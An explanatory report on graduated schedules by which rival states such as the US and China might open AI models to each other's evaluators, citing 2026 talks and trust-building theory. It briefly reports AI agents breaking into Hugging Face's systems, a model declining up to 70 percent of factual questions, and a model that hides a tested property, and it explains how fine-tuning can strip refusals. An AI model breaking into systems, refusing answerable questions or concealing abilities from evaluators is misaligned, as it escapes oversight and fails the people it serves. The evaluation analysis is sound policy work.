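# Graduated schedules for mutual AI model access between rival states

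## What a graduated schedule of model access is

A graduated schedule of model access is an agreed sequence of steps by which two rival states open their artificial intelligence (AI) models to each other's evaluators. The early steps reveal little, giving evaluators only documents about a model or the chance to ask it questions. Later steps let them retrain the model and finally examine its internal workings. Neither state moves to the next step until both have carried out the previous one as promised. The state or developer whose model is being examined is the host, and the rival's evaluators are the visitor. Because access is mutual, each state is both host and visitor.

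Each state wants to know what the other's models can do, for instance whether they could break into a power grid or help someone build a biological weapon. Neither wants to give the other the means to copy or attack its own models, but examining a model requires much the same access as spying on it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Siddiqui, McGurk and Mindermann, 2025) considers how cooperation on safety research can advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It still finds that research into verification mechanisms and shared protocols may suit such cooperation. Opening a finished model to a rival is a harder case than joint research, because the rival has access to the sensitive object itself from the first day of testing.

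Splitting access into steps limits what either side can lose at one time. A visitor who cheats while limited to asking questions gets some answers, but not the whole model, as it could if it had the model's full contents on a disk. The psychologist Charles Osgood used the same general idea in his 1962 strategy GRIT (Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction), in which one side announces and makes small unilateral concessions to invite a response. Diplomacy on AI is still near the lowest levels of access. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected Washington and Beijing to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

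### The running schedule

The schedule below is an illustration, not a negotiated text. Its steps come from the literature on how much access evaluators need, most of which concerns private companies and their auditors.

| Step | What the visitor gets | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Documents about the model and the host's test methods | Outside-the-box access |
| 1 | Queries: sending inputs and reading outputs | Black-box access |
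| 2 | Output probabilities: how likely each possible next word was | Grey-box access |
| 3 | Fine-tuning: further training on examples the visitor chooses | Disputed |
| 4 | Internals: activations, gradients and weights | White-box access |

These names for types of access follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024). Black-box access means sending inputs to a model and reading its outputs without seeing its internals. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as output probabilities. White-box access is full access to activations, gradients and weights, whether or not a copy may leave the host's premises. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including its documentation, code, training data and the developer's own test results. Step 0 includes only the least sensitive of this material, because a rival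 could learn more from a full account of how a host trains its models than from weeks of querying them.

Suppose two states have exchanged documents and move to step 1. Each puts a model behind an interface, and the other's evaluators question it for an agreed number of weeks. The schedule also contains triggers, which are written conditions for moving up a step, halting or rolling back. Rollback is the withdrawal of access already granted. The parties might move up a step once both teams have completed their tests on the declared model, and halt everything if an evaluator's questions look like an attempt to harvest answers in bulk.

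### Queries, logits, fine-tuning, activations and weights

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats.

A query is an input sent to the model for a response. For example, a visitor might paste in two hundred lines of code and ask where the security flaw is. The visitor can judge whether the answer is right but cannot see how the model arrived at it.

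A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token. Take a visitor who asks for help with a burglary, and suppose that only two opening tokens are in the running: "Sorry", with a logit of 5, and "Sure", with a logit of 2. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all the tokens. The result is about 95% for "Sorry" and 5% for "Sure". A visitor at step 1 sees refusal after refusal, and would need about 21 tries on average to meet the first "Sure". A visitor at step 2 reads the 5% off a single query. (The probabilities give away almost as much as the logits, since they fix every logit up to one constant that all the tokens share.)

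Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen examples. If a model refuses to discuss lock-picking, a visitor could train it on a few hundred lock-picking questions with frank answers, then ask it new ones. Good answers would show that the model already had the knowledge and that its earlier training had only taught it to refuse.

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same for every input. Activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. In a toy network that multiplies its input by 3, the 3 is a weight, and an input of 2 produces an activation of 6. A gradient measures how much a result changes relative to a small change in a number it depends on. Raising the weight from 3 to 3.1 raises the activation from 6 to 6.2, so the gradient with respect to the weight is 0.2 / 0.1, or 2.

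Evaluators can train a probe, a small separate network, to detect patterns in a model's activations. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained probes to tell lies from honest replies in four large language models. Unlike activations, a full set of weights lets anyone with the model's design and enough computing power run the model without the host's help.

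Step 4 therefore has a mild form, in which the visitor's tests run on the host's machines and only the results leave, and a drastic form, in which the visitor leaves with a copy. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that some developers may grant deeper access to evaluators who work on site than to those who connect from outside, so a schedule has to specify where the visitor works as well as how much the visitor can see.

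### Access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest classification of evaluator access. It separates three aspects that people often treat as one: access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. Access to the model ranges from none before release up to white-box. The information covers the model's training data, the set-up in which it runs, its safeguards and the developer's internal test results.

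They combine these into three access levels:

- **AL1** joins black-box access to minimal information. It is still a good deal more than an ordinary customer gets, since evaluators can also test versions without training against harmful answers, read the model's written reasoning and switch off its safety filters.
- **AL2** joins grey-box access to substantial information. It adds log-probabilities (the logarithms of the output probabilities), control over how the model picks its tokens, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data.
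- **AL3** joins white-box access to comprehensive information, including full activations and gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and complete internal test reports.

AL1 and AL2 give evaluators at least 20 business days, and AL3 gives them more. In practice, evaluators often get far less. For example, those who examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, had one week.

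AL1 corresponds to step 1 and part of step 0 of the running schedule, AL2 to steps 2 and 3, and AL3 to step 4. The match is only approximate because the AL levels add information along with model access, while the running schedule provides documents at the start. A real schedule would probably have to release documents in stages too, since a visitor who knows nothing about the training data will struggle to interpret the model's activations. More time with a model can also be more useful than deeper access to it. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries or computing power could sometimes make up for shallower access, so negotiators could ask for these when a host refuses to open the next step.

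Charnock and colleagues wrote for evaluators of companies under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Their safeguards are the part most affected by applying the work to rival states, which they did not have in mind. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that technical measures, non-disclosure agreements and supervised reading rooms can probably contain the risk. A non-disclosure agreement works because a court can enforce it and because an evaluator who breaks it loses future business. A state that breaks one for military advantage need not fear either consequence. Rivals could still use the list of things a visitor could see and the physical and technical controls, but the legal controls would work poorly between them.

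Even within one country, outside researchers' access to a model can be very limited. After AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models online, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven pre-agreed questions and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also report that the researchers could not query the main model involved, so the investigation did not reach step 1 for that model.

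In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) doubt that competing governments would grant each other deep access, and suggest using independent auditors as intermediaries. But they call this assumption conservative, noting that rivals have inspected each other's missile facilities.

### The dispute over the order of steps

The running schedule puts fine-tuning after output probabilities and before internals, but the literature does not agree on where fine-tuning belongs. Casper and colleagues count it among the things that white-box access makes possible. Charnock and colleagues do the same in their definition of white-box access, but their more detailed lists put fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box access. Those lists reserve white-box access for fine-tuning with a custom loss function, where the evaluator also decides what counts as an error during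 training.

One table by Brundage and colleagues lists custom fine-tuning as "outside-the-box", a category separate from the black, grey and white levels that also includes source code and training data. But another of their tables groups it with queries, internals and weights as a form of access to the system. Goyal and colleagues do not include fine-tuning in their scale, which runs from outputs to logits and then through the model's inner layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

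These rankings use different criteria. Fine-tuning ranks low if the criterion is how much of the model's internals a visitor sees. The visitor sends in examples, the host's computers do the training, and the visitor never sees the weights. Developers already sell fine-tuning to customers this way. But if the criterion is what the visitor can make the model do, fine-tuning ranks near the top, because the resulting model may no longer refuse anything. The running schedule ranks access by what the visitor sees. A host that fears misuse more than copying could reasonably let visitors read some activations before letting them train anything.

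The position of documents in the schedule also varies. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) ranks them above queries and below grey-box access, whereas the running schedule starts with them. Queries should arguably come first, because documents give the visitor only the host's word. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, since it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under examination.

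The labels for levels of access have no settled meaning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a scheme for investigating AI incidents, defines grey-box access as access to usage logs and the instructions given to a model, but not to its internals. Two governments could agree to "grey-box access" while one expects output probabilities and the other expects usage logs. A workable schedule would have to name the operations it permits, such as "read the probabilities of the twenty most likely tokens", instead of using colour labels.

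### Four questions for each step

Whatever the order, the evidence on each step has to answer four questions.

One test of a step is whether the visitor learns enough from it to make it worth having. Queries can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model that hides a property under test leaves the same record of behaviour as a model that never had it.

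Even ordinary queries pose a risk to the host, because a rival can train its own model on the answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and deeper access can expose more.

Each side needs a way to check that the other is keeping to the terms. The visitor needs to know that the model it examines is the one the host actually uses, and the host needs to know what the visitor does with the results. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. Only the highest, which they call "treaty-grade", is meant to hold against a well-resourced party that takes every chance to cheat. In January 2026 they judged this level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

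If things go wrong, the host can withdraw access to stop the visitor from learning more, but it can't undo what the visitor has already learned. A host can shut down an interface in minutes, but the visitor will still have the transcripts. A visitor that has a copy of the weights can keep using the model for as long as it has computers to run it.

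## What has been proposed, agreed and refused

No government or research institute appears to have published a full graduated schedule of model access for two states. The nearest proposals recommend either building confidence gradually, with no mention of model access, or preparing ways for governments to check compliance with an agreement, without specifying what evaluators could see. Nearly all of these proposals concern the United States and China, which agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks on AI after a two-year gap.

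### The nearest proposals

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make the clearest case for moving gradually in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary. They want officials and technical experts from both countries to meet regularly and compare their testing protocols and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The talks would cover a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. Red lines and limits on releasing models might come later, once regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

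MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to US models off the agenda, and under their plan neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. The plan is therefore not a graduated schedule of access. They grant that Chinese institutions might find the latest American models useful for defending their own computer systems, but they agree with the industry analyst Paul Triolo that such access is "politically radioactive" in Washington. This judgement is about American politics in July 2026 and leaves open whether limited access would be safe or useful.

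Their example of what the talks might achieve is the 2024 statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government already favoured that policy, so neither had to give anything up to adopt it. They negotiated only when and how to announce it. Letting a rival examine a model would require giving something up, so the 2024 statement is poor evidence that either government would do it.

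Other American analysts want more from the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas are too ambitious for the next phase.

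Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* comes closer to a staged arrangement. It predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years to produce a set of overlapping arrangements, including technical channels between expert bodies and narrow confidence-building measures. These would start with the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons and, in the most optimistic scenario, extend to loss of control over AI systems and to self-improving AI. However, the stages are subjects of discussion, and a government could work through all of them without letting a rival query its models.

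The Asia Society analysis also identifies a practical obstacle to a schedule of access. Each side would need a team that can examine a model and an authority that can make a company provide access to it, but neither country has a single body that can do both. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience of testing advanced models. But it can't stop a company from releasing a model, and it depends on voluntary agreements for access. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publishing its evaluations. China has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of its most advanced models. If only one side had a capable testing team, that side would learn more from the same level of access.

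Analysts disagree about who attended the governments' most recent attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. Asia Society says the channel consisted of generalist diplomats and White House national security staff, without the institutions that understood advanced models or had authority over them. On either account, the two delegations could not have compared test results, let alone supervised access to a model.

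The most detailed American plan for verification is by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. In August 2026 it made 23 recommendations on the risks of using AI to automate AI research. One is that the US government should use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept and whether the two states should check each other directly or rely on outside auditors. At home, CAISI would help lead a consortium to build and test verification tools and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP cites Cold War nuclear agreements as evidence that rivals can check each other without trust.

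IFP also wants Washington to tighten controls on chips, to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models and to protect model weights from theft. It estimates the American lead at about eight months and thinks these policies could at best extend it to more than two years. These aims are compatible with verification, because inspectors can check a data centre without reading the weights, but they limit how far access could go. A government could adopt all 23 recommendations without opening a model to Chinese evaluators.

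Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing forum based partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from this and other precedents that talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. A schedule of access would also need regular meetings, because someone has to decide whether each step went as promised.

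### Chinese proposals

Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the fullest Chinese proposal in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao suggests that the relevant agencies first name emergency contact points for AI incidents, which could develop into a more formal crisis mechanism. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release and ways of reporting incidents. The two governments could also draw up voluntary lists of AI-enabled cyber activities that both consider unacceptable.

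Xiao proposes a graduated plan for communication. It starts with contact points, which require little trust, and moves to more demanding arrangements if those work. The technical group could carry out step 0 of the running schedule, the exchange of documents and test methods, but Xiao does not propose that each side test the other's models.

Xiao also sets out political conditions. Governments should avoid imposing sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, and researchers should be able to take part without risking their future travel or their institutions' reputation. Meetings could be held online or in third countries. Xiao also criticizes Beijing, which had not published a clear agenda for the talks by September 2026 and had left Washington to shape much of it. These are a scholar's recommendations and do not commit the Chinese government.

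Unofficial talks began before the official ones. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records that the centre and Brookings have held an unofficial expert dialogue on AI, known as "Track 2", since October 2019. Experts at such meetings could work out the details of an access agreement before officials adopt it, but they cannot order a developer to open its model.

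### Parallel work or matching moves

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) argues that each country should test and safeguard its own models because its own security requires it, without making safety conditional on what the other does. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". MacCarthy and Schonander adopt the same principle.

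Sheehan thinks talks spread good safety methods and let each government see what the other is doing, so that neither has to assume its rival is racing ahead with no precautions. He would share a technique with an adversary if it made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. If the technical details seemed too risky to share, officials could discuss their general approach to testing.

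None of this depends on trusting the other side's promises. Sheehan writes that the Americans can't simply accept Chinese officials' word that they take a danger seriously. But a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. That is useful evidence of competence, but much weaker evidence about any particular model, because officials may understand a danger well and still oversee a model that poses it.

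The parallel approach works best where a state benefits from its own precautions. A government that checks whether its models can help design a pathogen makes its citizens safer even if its rival checks nothing. But when a state opens a model to a rival, the host takes the risk and the visitor gets most of the information. The host may benefit if the visitor finds a flaw or stops assuming the worst. Unless those benefits outweigh the risk, the host has a reason to open its model only if it can examine the rival's model in return. Parallel action could therefore lead two rivals to exchange test methods, but probably not to do much more.

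Sheehan objects to bargaining because safety is a hard technical problem that requires sustained effort. If China offered to do more safety work in exchange for looser chip controls, he expects the work would be half-hearted and thinks the United States should reject the offer. This is a good argument against trading safety for chips, since a government can announce tests and then run them badly, but it is a weaker argument against trading access for access. A visitor can tell on the first day whether it can query the model, although it still needs a way to confirm that the host really uses that model.

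Under conditional access, when one side delays, the other stops too, so a dispute over the number of permitted queries could hold up tests that both countries need. Parallel work would continue through such a dispute. States can combine the two approaches by continuing their own safety testing and incident warnings whatever the other side does, and making only access to their models depend on a matching move. Sheehan does not propose this, and neither do MacCarthy and Schonander, though Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient and treats binding agreements as a possible bonus.

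### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any negotiated limits on AI. They argue that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They add that China is behind in several critical areas, so rules that slow everyone down would help it catch up.

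They consider verification almost impossible because the same model can write a legal brief and a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see. They also hold that computing time, weights, engineers and electricity can't be inspected or capped, but they don't examine particular inspection tools. A footnote discloses that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing this argument, working from a conversation with one of the authors, and that both authors edited it. IFP is more optimistic about computing equipment, since it recommends checking the location of chips and building a data centre that outsiders could verify.

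Dodge and Hochberg write about limits on AI, but a schedule of access need not impose any. Letting evaluators query a finished model does not slow the development of the next one, so their point about China catching up under common rules is much weaker here. Their point about unequal enforcement still applies. An American company might give evaluators access to its real model because the law required it, while a Chinese company, with its government's approval, presented a weaker one.

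They also warn that sharing technology for peaceful purposes can spread the means to misuse it, citing the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. That risk grows as a schedule moves from queries to model internals, so it is a reason to limit or refuse the later steps, but only a weak reason to refuse an exchange of test methods.

### What the two governments did in 2026

The current talks began with President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. On 19 May, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who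 took charge of the American side, doubted that the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He also spoke of taking American practices and values to the rest of the world.

Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump also wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Even so, the visit produced the most concrete agreement so far. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It also announced a bilateral channel for incidents, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

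China's State Council issued almost the same text but kept the term "AI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two versions together. In both, the governments agree to "exchange views" in the dialogue, but neither version mentions testing or model access. The incident channel is not part of the running schedule, because it lets one government warn the other after something has gone wrong but does not let either examine a model beforehand. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

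Bessent made the first official reference to something like step 0 on 10 November, when he said he expected an exchange of testing practices. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted his prepared remarks, which he gave to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He also wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", but he was talking about relations between the two countries in general and did not make either side's disclosures depend on the other's.

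Secrecy may limit even an exchange of test methods. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a classified test of advanced models' cyber abilities. Asia Society says that publishing the test's thresholds could reveal what the United States knows about attack and defence in cyberspace. American officials could still describe how they organise their testing, or share methods for less sensitive risks. But most proposals put cybersecurity among the first risks to discuss, and Washington has most reason to withhold the most informative documents on that subject.

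Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. No written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Foreign Ministry said both countries should keep AI under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

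Trump then announced that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed about their content, timing or application. The expected exchange of testing practices had a clearer purpose than either of the Shenzhen announcements, but public accounts of the meeting did not confirm that the exchange had taken place.

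The timing of the summit was a small test of Xiao's advice about sanctions. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. The meeting still went ahead. But talks put very little at risk for either side, and a government that had opened its models to its rival might react differently to a new restriction.

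### Mythos and the June access order

Requests for access have been received less warmly than requests for talks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could protect their systems against attacks that Mythos made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos.

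Anthropic's refusal shows how sensitive even ordinary use of a powerful model can be, but it did not test reciprocal access. A private company turned down a think tank, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not mention any offer of access to a Chinese model in return. A state might answer a rival state differently if it could examine something of equal value. The case is still relevant because a schedule would begin with use of a model, which is the form of access Anthropic granted to its partners and denied to the think tank.

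On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Three days later the US government sent the company an export control order restricting foreign access to Fable and Mythos. Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model from public use. Asia Society attributes the order to fears that foreign adversaries and others could "jailbreak" Fable by getting past its safeguards. Dodge and Hochberg found the order's wording vague and could not tell whether the controls covered the models themselves, their use or both.

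By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, but it still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved users in the United States. The order applied to foreigners in general, so it is not evidence of what the US government would accept from China in a reciprocal deal. It does show that an American developer can't act as host without its government's consent, and that the government can close access and partly reopen it within about five weeks. A Chinese team would therefore need some guarantee that its testing period would not be cut short.

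Governments are likely to be more comfortable giving visitors access to a version of a model with its safeguards on, like Fable, but evaluators looking for dangerous abilities often need the safeguards off. Negotiators would have to specify which version visitors get. Otherwise, the parties could carry out step 1 as promised and learn little about the risks that concern them.

### Access that developers already grant

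Two commercial rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already carried out something close to a mutual step 1. They tested each other's models in June and July 2025, and in August both published results under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to customers. The companies queried the models through APIs, and each relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

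Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons, while o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of its tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when several conflicted, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Competitors can therefore learn something useful about each other's models from queries alone, and can publish findings unflattering to themselves.

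The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude after accusing OpenAI of breaking the terms of service, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude* (2025). Anthropic said it would still provide access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Two states could adopt a similar rule, so that a dispute over commercial use of a model would not automatically end agreed testing.

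Government institutes sometimes get access before a model is released. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have arrangements that let CAISI evaluate advanced models, according to Asia Society. The US Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to test Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret environment. The June 2026 executive order encourages but does not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to the most capable models before release.

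Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested American models before release. In 2024 it worked with its American counterpart, CAISI's predecessor, to evaluate an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests show that a foreign government can examine an unreleased model while the developer keeps control of it. But Britain is a close American ally, and it did not have to give access to a comparable British model in return.

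In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed a further kind of access, in which AI companies would embed outside evaluators. It also called for industry coordination and international cooperation on the pace of development. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. Both were pledges, and what the evaluators learn will depend on the access they receive. The evaluators would be third parties, not employees of a competing developer, so the arrangement resembles independent auditing more than mutual inspection.

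All these cases are a weak guide to what rival states would do. OpenAI and Anthropic work under the same legal system and could sue each other over misuse of access. They tested models already on sale, so neither had to expose its most secret work, and they risked mainly commercial losses. A state that opens an unreleased model may reveal a weapon or a weakness in its defences. The testing procedures may still be useful, including a written list of the safeguards to switch off and a right for both sides to publish their findings.

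Rival states would also start from unequal positions. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights. In 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing to offer access in return. American evaluators can query such models, fine-tune them and examine their activations on their own computers, so they need no agreement for steps 1 to 4. Chinese evaluators can do the same with American open-weight models, but not with closed ones such as Mythos.

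This weakens China's bargaining position in a step-for-step exchange, because it would be offering access that Americans already have. To match the opening of a closed American model, China would have to offer something that cannot be downloaded, such as an unreleased model, the versions its government uses, or details of training data and safeguards. This would change if Chinese developers stopped publishing the weights of their best models. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to use the talks to press China to abandon open models, because Beijing would see this as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such pressure would also put at risk the deepest access American evaluators now have to Chinese models.

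## Why small first steps could build trust, in theory

Exchanging testing practices, as Bessent expected the two governments to do, would carry little risk, and letting a rival query a model would carry more. Neither government knows in advance whether the other would keep to the terms, and it can find out only by taking some risk. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have worked on this problem since the Cold War, and many advise starting small. Their reasons differ and lead to different conclusions about how far a schedule can go.

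### Osgood's six rules

Charles Osgood designed GRIT for the nuclear arms race and published it in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought each superpower was doing nothing while it waited for the other to make concessions, and he wanted one side to end the wait. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes his ground rules for these unilateral initiatives, which come to this:

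1. The risk of each initiative should depend on how far the opponent has reciprocated.
2. Initiatives should vary in kind and place, and include cultural, scientific, economic, political and legal moves as well as disarmament.
3. Until the announcement, the opponent should be unable to predict what the next initiative will be, or where and when it will come.
4. The side making the initiatives must sincerely want to reduce tension, because allies and enemies will soon notice if it does not.
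5. It should announce each initiative publicly in advance, present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and explicitly invite a response.
6. It should keep the initiatives going for a considerable time, even if the opponent does not respond at once or tension rises elsewhere.

Osgood wanted a state to continue its initiatives even if its rival did not respond, but to adjust their risk according to the rival's response. A state can do both by continuing low-risk gestures while holding back riskier ones. For example, a government could publish its methods for testing whether models help with biological weapons, explain that it wants to reduce tension, and ask its rival to do the same. If the rival stayed silent, the government could publish more methods but would not let the rival query a model.

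A graduated schedule of access is negotiated, so both sides can open their models on the same day and neither has to move first. Under GRIT, by contrast, one side moves first with nothing promised in return. Osgood called this "more like courtship than marriage", with each side watching the other and sometimes leading, sometimes following. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* treats both methods as ways to overcome distrust, and notes that step-by-step agreements let each side test the other's good faith while risking little.

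A schedule also breaks some of Osgood's rules by design. The rival knows exactly what comes next, because evaluators need time to prepare, and the steps stop if the rival fails to match one. GRIT is more useful before a schedule exists. Osgood thought initiatives might give negotiations the momentum they lacked, and a unilateral release of test methods could do that for talks about access.

Researchers have since tested GRIT on people in laboratory games and looked for it in the unilateral moves of John F. Kennedy and Mikhail Gorbachev. But the rules alone do not explain why a hostile state would reciprocate a concession instead of just accepting it.

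### Small bargains and costly signals

The economist Thomas Schelling offered one explanation in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose two people each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever pays second will be tempted to keep the money, and since both can see this, neither wants to pay first. If they instead pay in a thousand instalments of $1,000, each can stop as soon as the other does, so neither risks more than $1,000 at a time. Both also know that the next payment depends on the current one.

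The parties could divide queries in the same way. A host could answer 1,000 questions, wait until its own evaluators had received 1,000 answers from the other side, and then continue. Tests on the host's computers could be divided by the hour. A copy of the weights is hard to divide, because the visitor either has a model it can run or does not.

Schelling also pointed out that people may have to bargain over something they can observe, even when they care about something else. A host cares whether the visitor uses answers from its model to build better weapons, but if the visitor promised not to and broke that promise, the host would probably never find out. A limit on queries is a better term to put in a schedule because both sides can count them.

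Unlike the two donors in Schelling's example, rival states often don't know what each other wants. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd studies costly signals between such states, which are actions that a state with hostile aims would lose too much by taking. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other this way if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

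*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains why that condition should hold. Both kinds of state value their security and lose the same amount if they cooperate and the other side exploits them. But a hostile state also gives up what it could have gained by exploiting the other side, so it always gives up more by cooperating.

In an access schedule, a state can send such signals by opening its own model and by not taking everything it could from its rival's. Opening a model is a weak signal if it gives the rival nothing new, for example when anyone can already download the weights.

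In the summary of a research project, the economist Joel Watson explains that starting on a small scale may lead a partner with no interest in lasting cooperation to cheat early, while the stakes are low. He gives the example of arms reductions, where countries rarely make a huge agreement quickly because it would be disastrous for the one that kept its word if the other cheated.

Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who jointly set the stakes of their relationship, then repeatedly and separately decide whether to cooperate or betray each other. In the most efficient arrangements available to them, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and good and bad partners soon separate. Two good partners can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they were about each other at the start.

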